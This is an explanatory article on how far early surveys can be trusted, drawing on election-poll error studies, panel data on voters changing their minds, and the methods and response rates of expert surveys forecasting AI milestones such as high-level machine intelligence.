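# How Reliable Is a Single Early Survey? Polls, Expert Forecasts and AI Deployment

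## What one early survey can measure

A survey puts the same questions to a limited number of people to learn about a larger group. Many surveys are about the future. Pollsters ask voters about an election months away, market researchers ask households whether they plan to buy a car, and researchers ask computer scientists when machines will be able to do a given kind of work. The horizon is the time between a survey and the outcome it concerns, and an early survey is one with a long horizon. How far to trust it depends on what can go wrong in between, which depends on what the researchers asked and whom. Elections are useful for studying this problem because polls can be compared with the vote count. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern events decades away, so much of the evidence on their reliability has to come from fields where the outcomes are already known.

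### Three kinds of question

With an intention question, a researcher asks people what they themselves will do. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, use the example of a New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 registered American voters. Interviewers asked whom they would vote for if the 2024 presidential election took place that day. Donald Trump was the choice of 49% and Joe Biden of 41%, while 10% did not know or would not answer. Interviewing ended on 2 July, and Biden left the race on 21 July, so voters never faced that choice on a ballot. The case is extreme, but every early poll has the same limitation. Pollsters want to know what people will do on election day but can directly measure only what people believe now, as Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) point out in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election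 Polls*.

An expectation question is about what will happen, such as who will win an election or whether an AI system will pass a certain test by 2030. Answers to an intention question are useful if the respondents resemble the people who will act, because the outcome is the sum of those people's actions. Respondents to an expectation question don't need to play any part in the outcome, so their knowledge and judgement matter more than whom they resemble.

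Researchers can also ask respondents how likely something is, either in their own behavior or in the world. A voter might give a 20% chance of ending up with a different candidate, which is a stated switching probability. Such answers distinguish people who barely lean towards an option from people who are certain of it. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. An event given a 70% chance can fail to occur without proving the forecast wrong, and only many such forecasts, compared with what happened, can show whether the probabilities are reliable.

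Surveys of AI experts rely heavily on expectation questions in this probabilistic form. Researchers may ask for the probability that a milestone will have arrived within a given number of years, typically 10, 20 and 50. Or they may ask for the years by which that probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both versions should in principle give the same curve, but in practice the choice of wording affects the answers. The researchers then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine the curves into a group forecast.

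### The margin of error

Published polls usually carry a margin of error, often about 3 percentage points either way. It measures how far a random sample is likely to differ from the whole population by chance. For a simple random sample the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The fraction under the root is the variance of that share from one random sample to the next, and its square root is the standard error. About 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters typically report it for that case, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,000), or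 0.0158, and the margin is 3.1 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, a pollster needs four times as many people to halve it. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 respondents only reduces it to 2.2 points.

In an invented survey, 1,000 randomly selected people are asked which of two options they intend to choose in a few months. Option A gets 46%, option B gets 40%, and 14% are undecided. The margin of error on each option's share is about 3 points, but the margin on A's lead is larger, because a sample that happens to contain too many supporters of A will probably contain too few of B. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the rule of thumb that the margin on a lead is about twice the margin on one share. Here the exact figure is 5.7 points. A's 6-point lead is just outside that margin, so it would be fair to report that A was ahead on the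 day of the survey, but this doesn't establish that A will win.

### What the margin leaves out

Sampling error is often larger than the simple formula implies. Pollsters give extra weight to groups that are hard to reach, and Pew Research Center explains that this makes the sample more representative but also widens the margin of error. Pew's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) lists 5,511 respondents and a margin of 1.8 points, where the formula above would give 1.3. A margin of sampling error has no proper meaning for surveys that people join by clicking a link, because the respondents are not randomly drawn. AAPOR states that no poll has a measurable overall margin of error, since nobody can calculate the errors that come from sources other than sampling.

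Statisticians can, in theory, combine chance error and bias into one measure, the mean square error, which is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. Bias is the error that would remain if the pollster repeated the same survey many times and averaged the results. Suppose the invented survey overstates A by 2 points because B's supporters are less willing to answer. With 1,000 respondents, the typical error on A's share (the root of the mean square error) is about 2.5 points. With 10,000 respondents it is still 2.1, because the larger sample removes most of the chance error but doesn't reduce the bias.

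Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured total error in practice by comparing 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most of the reported margins implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 88% of the presidential polls and only 73% of the Senate polls. These polls all came from the last three weeks of a campaign, when few people were still changing their minds. An early survey is subject to the same kinds of error, plus any error caused by changes between the survey and the outcome.

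Simply doubling every published margin would be a mistake, though. A reanalysis, *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022), found that the earlier estimates of bias were too high by 10% for presidential elections and by 25% for Senate elections. The doubling also doesn't carry over to other kinds of survey. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) relays Raphael Nishimura's objection that small, carefully drawn random samples tend to have less total error than huge samples of volunteers, even though the small samples have wider stated margins.

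The rest of the error in an early survey has several sources, and they call for different remedies.

A survey's result depends partly on who answers. Some people have no chance of selection, such as those without internet access in an online survey, and many of those selected do not take part. For the 2024 poll described above, which published a margin of error of 2.8 points, callers tried more than 113,000 voters to get 1,532 interviews, a response rate of about 1.4%. A low response rate does not prove that the result is biased, since the people who declined may hold much the same views as those who agreed, but the poll contains no information about the views of those who declined. Weighting by age or education helps only if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who do not.

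The order of the questions or the choice of a phrase can also change answers, and a respondent may understand a question differently from the person who wrote it. This is a modest problem when voters choose between two named candidates, but a more serious one when AI experts have to interpret phrases such as "every task".

Undecided respondents make up 14% of the invented survey, more than twice A's lead, so their choices could settle the outcome even if nobody else changed their mind. They may not divide evenly. In the American Upper Midwest in 2016, undecided voters broke heavily for Trump, which Pew Research Center (2020) lists as one reason the polls there missed.

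People who gave an answer may also switch. A respondent is stable if their later act or answer matches the earlier one. If 50 of A's supporters move to B and 50 of B's move to A, 100 of the 1,000 respondents have changed their minds, but the totals are the same. The gross change is 10% and the net change is zero. A pollster who questions new people each time can measure only the net change. Measuring the gross change requires a panel, a group of people who are each questioned more than once.

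Finally, many respondents may move in the same direction because of shared news or a shared error, and these changes do not cancel out. If 3% of all respondents switch from A to B after a scandal, the two options tie at 43%, and neither a larger sample nor a second survey on the same day as the first would have revealed the coming change. Polls can also share an error without any news. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated that polls of the same election had, on average, about 2 points of error in common. Averaging many polls does not remove this shared error, which probably arises because pollsters struggle to reach the same groups and use similar methods to guess who will vote.

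### Feasible, achieved and in wide use

Everyone knows what outcome a question about an election refers to, but a question about a technology could refer to at least three, which can happen years apart. A task may become technically feasible for machines, somebody may build a system and show that it works (achievement), or people and firms may use such systems widely (deployment).

The longest-running series of AI surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), is mostly about feasibility. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. A task can therefore count as feasible before any AI has done it. Their most ambitious milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI),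 which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Some respondents may not have followed it. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) thought some might have read a related question, about the automation of all occupations, as one about adoption.

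The distinction between feasibility and deployment matters because different people control them. A few well-funded laboratories can make it feasible to automate a task, but deployment depends on many separate decisions by others. In truck driving, one of the occupations in the ESPAI questionnaire, a working self-driving truck is a single engineering result. Before such trucks carry most freight, thousands of haulage firms have to decide that they are worth the price, insurers have to cover them, and authorities have to allow them on the road. Some firms will wait to see how their competitors fare. A researcher can ask the firms what they intend to do, though they may change their minds, as voters do. An AI scientist who forecasts deployment is judging decisions that other people will make.

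### Who answers the AI surveys

Three projects supply most of the evidence on what AI experts expect. ESPAI began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted every author at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. They published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey ran again in 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 round added authors from four more publication venues. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the two original conferences and recontacted the 2016 respondents for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They asked their main sample about a looser definition of human-level machine intelligence than ESPAI's, under which machines collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

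The newest project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader group of 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also includes members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). Panellists forecast capability and adoption in separate questions, so one question may cover an AI system's score on a mathematics test and another the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI.

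| Survey | When | Whom the researchers approached | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) |
| 2019 survey | September 2019–March 2020 | 2,652 authors from the same two conferences | 524 (20%), of whom 296 gave usable forecasts |
| 2019 survey, repeat group | Same survey | The 352 respondents of 2016 | 84 (24%), of whom 49 could be matched to their earlier answers |
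| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Recent authors from the same two conferences | 738 (17%) |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Recent authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) |
| LEAP | Monthly since June 2025 | Experts in four fields, superforecasters, the public | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public |

For the conference surveys, the researchers invited all the authors and about a fifth or fewer replied, so random sampling error is a minor concern compared with who chose to reply. In 2016, Grace and colleagues kept the subject of the survey out of the invitation and found only small differences between respondents and non-respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had somewhat weaker citation records and were more likely to work in universities. Among LEAP's experts, 28% had ties to effective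 altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and report that the main results barely changed. That is reassuring about the characteristics they measured, but people may also decline a survey for reasons that no database records.

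The projects also differ in whether they can show that people changed their minds. Results from two rounds of ESPAI may differ because opinions changed or because different people replied. LEAP follows the same people over time. It pays them to take part and awards prizes for accuracy on questions with preset rules for judging answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave of summer 2025.

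## How accuracy falls as the outcome gets further away

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues checked only polls from the last three weeks of a campaign against results. To measure how accuracy changes over a longer horizon, researchers need polls from much earlier in many election cycles. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien collected such polls for American presidential elections, and Wlezien and Will Jennings later did the same for 45 countries.

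### Matching old polls to results

The obvious approach would be to follow the polls of one election from day to day. Early in a cycle, though, there can be weeks without a poll, and the random error in each one hides small movements of opinion. Erikson and Wlezien lined up many elections by the number of days left before the vote. Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson, in *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, explain the procedure. For a horizon of 200 days, they take the poll share of each party or candidate at that point in every election and fit a straight line relating it to the eventual result:

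vote share = a + b × (poll share 200 days before) + error

They repeat the calculation for 199 days, 198 days and so on up to the vote.

The slope b is the fraction of a poll lead that tends to last until election day. With a slope of 0.8, a 10-point lead in the polls becomes an expected 8-point lead in the vote, and with a slope of zero, the early lead doesn't help predict the vote. The explained variance, R², is the fraction of the variation in results that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. The mean absolute error, which doesn't depend on the line, is the average gap between the raw poll share and the vote share.

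An early poll can help predict the vote even when its raw figure is far off. In one simulated example from Wlezien and colleagues, the regression line has a slope of 0.8 and an R² of 0.97. Anyone who knows that line can predict the vote to within about 2 points, but the raw polls miss by 8.6 points on average. In another example, the slope is 1 and R² is slightly lower at 0.93, but the raw polls miss by only 3.6 points.

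Erikson and Wlezien, in *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, applied the method to close to 2,000 national polls covering every presidential race from 1952 to 2008. Morris (2023), in *Where does the 2024 election stand one year out?*, reports that R² was roughly zero 300 days before the election, in January of the election year. According to the political scientist John Sides, it then rises sharply for about three months, while the primaries make the eventual nominees better known, and even more sharply in the last three months before the election.

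Voters in parliamentary systems settle on a choice earlier than voters in presidential ones. For *The Timeline of Elections* (2015), Jennings and Wlezien assembled more than 26,000 polls from 312 election cycles, going back to 1942. Poll shares already bore some relation to the results 900 days before the election. At 200 days, predicting results from the polls with a fitted line gave a typical error of 4 points in parliamentary elections and 6 in presidential ones, and this difference had almost disappeared by election day. They note that British polls begin to indicate the result years before the vote. A likely reason is that voters have known the parties for decades, whereas most voters may not know a presidential candidate in January of the election year.

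Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, also looked at raw polls, using an enlarged archive of 351 elections. Polls missed a party's share by an average of close to 4 points 150 to 200 days before the vote, about 3 points at 50 days and under 2 points on the eve of the vote. At 200 days, the average error was 3.3 points for legislative elections and 5.9 for presidential ones. In a two-candidate race, the error on the lead is about twice the error on one party's share.

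Independent errors combine through their squares. If a poll's typical error is 4 points six months before the vote and 2 points on the eve, the longer horizon accounts for about 3.5 points (√(16 − 4)), not the 2 that simple subtraction gives. This slightly overstates the effect of voters changing their minds, because pollsters run more polls as the vote approaches, which by itself reduces the error.

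There are two reasons to be cautious about the early end of these curves. In the 45-country archive, about 90% of the last 200 days before an election had no poll, and the researchers filled the gaps partly from the next poll, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The number of polls also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because polls of the same election tend to have similar errors. Tudor (2023), in *Towards a New Ontology of Polling Inaccuracy*, examined 11,832 campaign polls from 497 elections and found that a poll's error depended meaningfully on which election it covered. The nearly 2,000 polls of American presidential races cover only 15 elections.

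### Early polls in American elections

Polls taken about a year before American presidential elections from 1944 to 2012 missed the margin between the candidates by about 11 points on average, according to an analysis by Harry Enten cited in Voter Study Group's *A More Decisive Electorate May Be Making Early Polls Better* (2019). Political Wire's *It's Too Early for General Election Polls* (2019) adds that the analysis used only November and December polls that tested the eventual nominees. Nobody knew at the time which matchups those would be, so the 11-point average doesn't account for the risk that an early poll tests a matchup that never happens.

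The error also varies widely between elections. *How Good Are National Polls This Early?* relays an analysis by Morris that puts the average error eight months before the election at about 8 points. In 1980 Jimmy Carter led Ronald Reagan by 14 points at that stage and lost by 10, an error of 24 points. The error was 19 points in 1992 and 8 in 2000. Despite these errors in the margin, the candidate who led in March usually won.

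Recent early polls have done better. In late 2015 Hillary Clinton led Donald Trump by 5 points, and she won the popular vote by 2. Voter Study Group cites an error of about 4 points for polls 300 days before that election. Joe Biden led national polling averages throughout 2020 and won the popular vote by 4.5 points. Even the final polls overstated his margin, with leads of 7.2 and 8 points in two polling averages (Panagopoulos 2021).

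A year before the 2024 election, Morris's average had Trump ahead of Biden by half a point. *Trump Has the Early Edge Over Biden* (Trende, 2024) cites an average that had Trump ahead by 2.1 points in early March. Both were very close, for polls taken so early, to Trump's final popular-vote margin of about 1.5 points, but they measured a race against Biden, whom Kamala Harris had replaced by the election.

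The small errors of early polls in recent presidential elections don't show that the polls contained much information, because the elections were close. Somebody who ignored the polls and predicted a tie every time would have missed by about 2 points in 2016, 4.5 in 2020 and 1.5 in 2024, which is hard for any early poll to beat. Morris does cite evidence that presidential preferences are more stable than they used to be, which gives some support to the idea that early polls have become reliable.

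For polls from the last two weeks of the campaign, AAPOR (2025) reports an average error on the lead of 5.2 points in 2016, 5.3 in 2020 and 3.3 in 2024. These figures are based on individual polls, including polls of state races, so they are only roughly comparable with national averages.

Analysts disagree about when in the election year polls become useful. Split Ticket's *How Much Does Early Presidential Polling Matter?* (2023) finds that June polls have been roughly as predictive as polls from the end of October. Princeton Election Consortium's *February national polls are the best you get until August* (2016) holds that accuracy falls after February before recovering. There have been so few presidential elections that a couple of unusual years can distort the pattern, so neither claim deserves much weight. *Election Forecasting*, by Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien, uses 338 elections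 in 44 countries to weigh accuracy against advance notice, and finds that the best compromise typically comes two to three months before the vote.

### Why polls swing when results are predictable

Michael Dukakis led by 17 points at one point in the 1988 campaign but lost by 8. *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, by Gelman and King, contrasts cases like this with political scientists' ability to predict presidential results to within a few points from information available months earlier, such as the state of the economy. If campaign events change how people intend to vote, it is odd that results end up so close to forecasts that leave out those events. It is also odd that candidates gain support during their own party's convention, since everybody knows that it is coming and roughly what will happen there.

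Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, studied more than 67,000 individual answers from 49 polls in the 1988 campaign, along with poll totals from campaigns back to 1952. They argue that people answer early polls with whatever information they have. During the campaign, voters learn where the candidates stand, and by election day they choose according to what Gelman and King call "enlightened preferences", which depend on that knowledge and on lasting attachments such as party and ideology. A conservative who has barely heard of Dukakis may name him in July and vote for his opponent in November without any change in political views.

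Gelman and King acknowledged that they could not prove this and could show only that the polls and forecasts were consistent with it. Johnston and LaChance quote their argument that, since polls are known to move towards the forecasts, what needs explaining is why the polls start where they do. Part of the swing may also come from changes in who answers the polls. When a candidate has a good week, their supporters become more willing to talk to pollsters, so a small change in opinion can look like a large one.

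An economic forecast that is accurate to within a few points can identify the winner of a landslide, but not of a close race. With an error of 3 points, it would not have identified the winner of the popular vote in 2016 or 2024.

### Shocks that last and shocks that fade

How much to trust an early poll depends on whether changes in opinion last or fade. To compare these two possibilities, suppose that news moves a candidate's share up or down each day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a number invented for illustration.

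If every change lasts, opinion follows a random walk. Today's share is yesterday's share plus today's shock, with no tendency to return to an earlier level. The variances of independent shocks add, so if daily shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the variance after 300 days is 300 × 0.3² = 27, and the standard deviation is √27, or about 5.2 points. The uncertainty keeps growing with the horizon. Today's level is still the best forecast, because the next move is as likely to be up as down.

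If changes fade, opinion has a normal level to which it tends to return. Suppose each day keeps 98% of the previous day's gap from that level and then adds a new shock:

gap today = 0.98 × gap yesterday + new shock

About half of any gap is gone after 34 days. The spread stops growing when new shocks add as much variance each day as fading removes. At that point the variance V satisfies V = 0.98² × V + 0.3², which gives V = 2.27 and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A forecast for 300 days ahead is therefore almost as certain as one for 100 days ahead, if the forecaster knows the normal level.

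In the table, the candidate stands at 54% today, and the normal level is 50%. The spread is the standard deviation of the outcome around the best forecast.

| Days ahead | Best forecast if changes last | Spread | Best forecast if changes fade | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 0.9 | 53.3% | 0.9 |
| 50 | 54% | 2.1 | 51.5% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 54% | 3.0 | 50.5% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 54% | 5.2 | 50.0% | 1.5 |

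When changes in opinion fade, forecasters should therefore adjust an early poll towards the normal level, and adjust it more the further away the outcome is. At 300 days the poll adds almost nothing to what the forecaster already knew. The table assumes that the pollster measured opinion exactly. A real poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, slightly more than the true spread of opinion around the normal level in this example. Roughly half of the gap between a poll result and the normal level is then likely to be sampling error. A poll showing 54% implies real support of about 51.9% on the day and a forecast of 50.7% for 50 days later.

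The size of past errors can't show which model is closer to the truth. With these numbers, the random walk gives an average miss of about 8 points on a two-candidate lead after 300 days, similar to the American record. But polls that start far from the normal level and then return to it could miss by just as much. The direction in which leads move is better evidence. In a random walk, a leader is as likely to gain ground as to lose it, so the slope in the timeline method should stay near 1, apart from sampling error. If changes fade, leads should shrink.

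Erikson and Wlezien (2012) report that leads tend to shrink. They also compared polls with prices in the Iowa market, where people bet real money on elections. The prices predicted better than raw polls, but polls discounted for this shrinkage, based on their historical relationship with the vote, beat the market more often than not.

But some changes last. In a slide presentation also called *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, Wlezien concludes that conventions matter quite a lot, debates hardly matter, and other events have small effects that add up to influence the final vote. He attributes most of a campaign's effect to bringing voters round to their underlying loyalties and their judgement of the government. A realistic model would have short-lived swings around a normal level that itself drifts slowly.

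In practice, the normal level is hard to find. Forecasters of American elections can estimate it from past votes and the economy, but if their estimate is off by 5 points, adjusting a poll towards it may make the forecast worse. Where there is no record of earlier outcomes, forecasters may have little basis for an estimate.

### The snapshot defence

Pollsters often respond to complaints about early polls by saying that a poll is a snapshot of opinion, not a forecast. In *Take “voting intention” polls with a pinch of salt*, Lord Ashcroft (2026), a British pollster and Conservative donor, goes further and argues that the accuracy of a midterm poll is "by definition unknowable". He points out that most polls ask how people would vote in an election tomorrow. If the interviews take place on a Wednesday, the imaginary election is on Thursday, and there is no result to compare with the poll.

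Ashcroft's own surveys ask people how likely they are, from 0 to 100, to end up voting for each party at the next general election, rather than how they would vote in an imaginary one. He counts anyone who gives a party at least 50 as its supporter. On this measure the right-wing party Reform UK was nine points ahead in October 2025, but by March 2026 it was level with the Conservatives and the Greens. In a later article, *Polling can produce vivid snapshots* (2026), Ashcroft suggests that such a question may pick up shifts in support before they become widely apparent. That is possible, but other pollsters also found Reform's lead narrowing from the autumn, and the general election that could test his figures hasn't happened yet.

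The defence is fair as far as the wording of the question goes. But if Gelman and King are right, an early poll is not quite a snapshot of how people would vote tomorrow, because a real election would follow a campaign and the respondents have not had one yet. Ashcroft describes something similar in his discussion groups, where people talk readily about prices and waiting lists for an hour, then shrug when he asks how they will end up voting. Often they add that they will have to read the manifestos.

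Saying that a poll is a snapshot rather than a forecast also doesn't help anyone who has to plan before the vote. A party deciding a year ahead where to spend its money needs a forecast, so it has to make its own allowance for the time left before the vote. Researchers who ask experts what they expect to happen can't use the snapshot defence, because they asked for a forecast.

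## How many people change their minds, and when it matters

To allow for the time left before a vote, a forecaster needs to know how many people will change their minds and whether they will mostly move in the same direction. Panel surveys provide evidence on both.

### Gross and net change

In an invented panel, 1,000 voters choose between two candidates in spring and vote in autumn.

| | Voted for A | Voted for B | Total in spring |
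|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A in spring | 478 | 42 | 520 |
| Chose B in spring | 28 | 452 | 480 |
| Total in autumn | 506 | 494 | 1,000 |

Seventy people switch, so the gross change is 7%. They split 60 to 40, with 42 leaving A and 28 joining. A's share falls from 52% to 50.6%, a net change of 1.4 points. B gains what A loses, so A's lead shrinks by twice as much, from 4 points to 1.2. For any two-candidate race:

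change in lead = 2 × g × (2d − 1)

Here g is the share of voters who switch and d is the fraction of switchers who go in the more common direction. The totals in the table would be the same whether 14 people left A and no one else switched, or 974 of the 1,000 switched.

A lead tends to shrink even if both candidates are equally good at keeping their supporters, because the larger group loses more people when the same percentage of each switches. If 7% of each side's supporters switch, a 10-point lead becomes 8.6 points. This is one reason the slope in the timeline method can be below 1. But unless more than half of all voters switch, the leader can fall behind only by losing supporters at a higher rate than the other candidate.

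### What panels have found

Robert Griffin, research director of the Voter Study Group, used an American panel covering two election cycles to compare how people said they would vote with how they later reported voting. Of those who voted in their district's 2012 race for Congress, 77% voted as they had said they would in December 2011, 7% had switched and 16% had been unsure. For the 2018 congressional elections, interviewers first asked in July 2017, five months earlier in the cycle, and 88% of voters did as they had said, 4% switched and 8% had been unsure.

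Voters in most other countries are less settled, even much closer to the vote. Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, combined surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017. Interviewers questioned new people every day of the campaign and returned to them after the vote, usually about two weeks later. Sixty days before the election, 71% of voters named the choice they later reported. On the final day, 88% did. Le Pennec and Pons conclude that between 17% and 29% of voters make up their minds in the last two months, depending on how many of the remaining 12% really decided at the last minute. Voters' own accounts give a much higher figure, with 48% saying they decided during the campaign.

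In the surveys that began earlier, Le Pennec and Pons found no increase in consistency between 120 and 60 days before the vote. People interviewed four months ahead were about as likely to have settled on a choice as those interviewed two months ahead. A survey's accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily fall steadily the earlier it is taken.

Party totals moved less than individuals did. The estimates imply that roughly one in six people who named a choice 60 days before the election voted for somebody else. If every change had gone in the same direction, 8% of voters switching would have explained the difference between the early and final totals. Even 8% probably overstates the net change in the whole electorate, because the average daily sample for each election contained fewer than 60 people with a stated choice, and a few chance switches can move the totals in a group that small.

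In the United States, the increase in consistency over the last 60 days was about two-thirds smaller than elsewhere, possibly because an American who changes sides usually has to cross to the opposing party, while voters in multiparty systems can move to a party with similar views. *Predicting the unpredicted* (Biddle, 2019) cites a Dutch panel in which 55% of members changed their party preference at least once over 58 interviews, but mostly stayed within one of two blocs. Those changes matter much more for forecasting each party's share than for forecasting which bloc will win.

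Biddle also cites political scientist André Blais's estimates of how likely voters are to change their choice when an election is 30 days away. The estimates are 8% in the United States, 13% in Britain, 18% in the Netherlands, 19% in Canada and 30% in New Zealand.

Biddle's own data come from the Australian election of May 2019, which the conservative Coalition won even though almost all the polls had Labor ahead. Members of an online panel gave their voting intentions in April and reported in June how they had voted. Of the 1,692 people with usable answers to both questions, 28.5% had changed their minds. The table gives each party's gains and losses as a percentage of its April supporters.

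| Party | Gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 23.7 | 16.5 | +7.2 |
| Labor | 20.7 | 20.8 | −0.1 |
| Greens | 30.3 | 32.9 | −2.6 |
| Other | 18.6 | 60.7 | −42.1 |

Labor lost a fifth of its supporters but replaced nearly all of them, so its April share in this panel was still a good guide to its final share. The Coalition's lead over Labor grew by only 2.6 points, despite a gross change of 28.5%.

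Biddle concluded that this volatility was a key reason for the polls' failure. Goot (2019), in *Did late deciders confound the polls?*, disagrees. In the panel, people left small parties for the Coalition, so if late switching had misled the pollsters, their final polls should have overstated the small parties. But those polls put the Greens and other small parties at 25.7% in total, and the result was 25.3%. Goot also points out that the panel's "votes" are what people remembered, or were willing to report, weeks later. About 8% of the panel reported voting for a party in the "other" group, which received 14.9% at the election, so the group's large loss in the table is probably exaggerated.

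An inquiry by Australian research and statistics associations also found no compelling evidence of a comprehensive late swing, its chair reports in The Conversation's *How can Australia reduce the risk of another systemic polling failure?*. The inquiry mainly blamed samples with too many graduates and too many politically engaged people. The panel is good evidence that many Australians changed their answers, but not that these changes made the polls wrong.

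### Real change and answer noise

Some people whose answers differ between interviews haven't changed their minds. They may have had no real opinion the first time, picked the wrong option or misremembered their vote. Among the voters Le Pennec and Pons studied, 6% named one choice on the last day before an election and later reported another. A few of them must really have changed their minds overnight, so at most 6% gave inconsistent answers for other reasons. This noise may be greater earlier in a campaign, when fewer people have a firm opinion. Griffin found similar rates of switching, 7% and 4%, over a much longer period. A good part of that switching could be noise, although American voters may give less noisy answers than the ten-country average.

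The political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known argument that apparent changes of opinion are mostly noise. He compared the answers that the same Americans gave to policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In his model, some respondents have fixed opinions, while those with no real opinion answer as if tossing a coin.

It takes three interviews to distinguish people who changed their minds from people who answer at random. If 100 out of 1,000 people change their answer to a yes-or-no question between the first and second interviews, all 100 may have changed their minds, or 200 people may be answering at random, half of whom happened to give a different answer the second time. In a third interview, people who really changed their minds should repeat their second answer, while about half of the random answerers who switched will go back to their first. On one of Converse's questions,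 about the government's role in power and housing, the answers fitted the random-answer model almost perfectly. On others the fit was looser, so some people may really have changed their minds.

Hill (2001) extended the model to include people whose opinions really change over time, and concluded that even the unstable respondents were not simply answering at random. Good Authority's *How much shifting* describes an American election panel in which about 11% of members changed their voting intention. Those who changed did not differ much from other members on questions of political fact, so ignorance probably does not fully explain the changes.

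Researchers can also estimate the amount of noise without sorting people into groups. Noise weakens the correlation between two interviews by the same amount however far apart they are, whereas the effect of real change builds up over time. If each interview is equally noisy, then:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

The term r₁₂ is the correlation between answers in the first and second interviews, and the other two terms are defined the same way. Reliability is the fraction of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion. If the correlation is 0.72 between neighboring interviews and 0.648 between the first and third, reliability is 0.8. Dividing 0.72 by 0.8 gives 0.9, the correlation between people's real opinions in neighboring interviews. If the correlation between the first and third interviews were also 0.72, all the changes in people's answers would be noise.

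This calculation can count a real but temporary change as noise. In Biddle's panel, 24.8% of people interviewed three times changed their answer between November 2018 and April 2019. Almost half of them changed again by the election, more than double the rate among everyone else. Of the people who supported the Coalition in November but not in April, 38% voted for it. They may have answered carelessly, or they may have been annoyed with the government in April and then forgiven it. Either way, their November answer still helps predict their vote, so a forecaster who has both answers shouldn't rely only on the latest one.

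Random changes in people's answers mostly cancel out, so noise exaggerates gross change much more than net change. Researchers who want to know how often people reconsider have to correct for this noise, but it is a smaller problem for those who only need the totals.

### Swings caused by who answers

Polls can also swing when hardly anybody has changed their mind. Suppose candidate A leads candidate B by 52% to 48%, and 10% of each side's supporters agree to an interview. After a bad week for A, only 9% of A's supporters agree. A poll will now show B ahead by 1.3 points, although A's real lead is still 4 points.

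Something similar happened in the 2012 American presidential campaign. Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about 4 points in mid-September, but after their first debate on 3 October, Romney led by just over 1 point on average. In Pew's polls, Obama's support fell from 51% to 46%, and the share of respondents who remembered voting for him in 2008 also fell by 5 points. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) considered whether the debate had changed how people remembered their 2008 vote or whether different people were answering the polls.

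To find out, they used a panel on the Xbox gaming platform, with 83,283 members who had answered at least once before the debate. Most were young men, but the researchers had recorded each member's party, ideology and 2008 vote at the start, so they could correct for changes in who answered from day to day. When they adjusted only for demographics, as most pollsters do, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote, it fell by two or three points. They used the 12,425 members who answered in both the week before and the week after the debate to estimate that 0.5% of voters had moved from Obama to Romney and 0.2% from Romney to Obama.

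Gelman and colleagues checked this against the research organization RAND's panel, which paid its members and got answers from about 80% of them. Among supporters of the two main candidates, Obama's share was 51% at its lowest point after the debate. In Pew's polls, which reached different people each time, it fell from 55% to 48%. The two panels recruited in very different ways, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that most of the swing came from changes in who answered.

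Other elections fit this account. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), a post on Gelman's blog, reports that Trump's supporters became more willing to answer polls after the Republican convention, and Clinton's after the Democratic one. Le Pennec and Pons examined 56 televised debates and found that they had no significant effect on the consistency of voters' choices or on the gap between early and final party shares.

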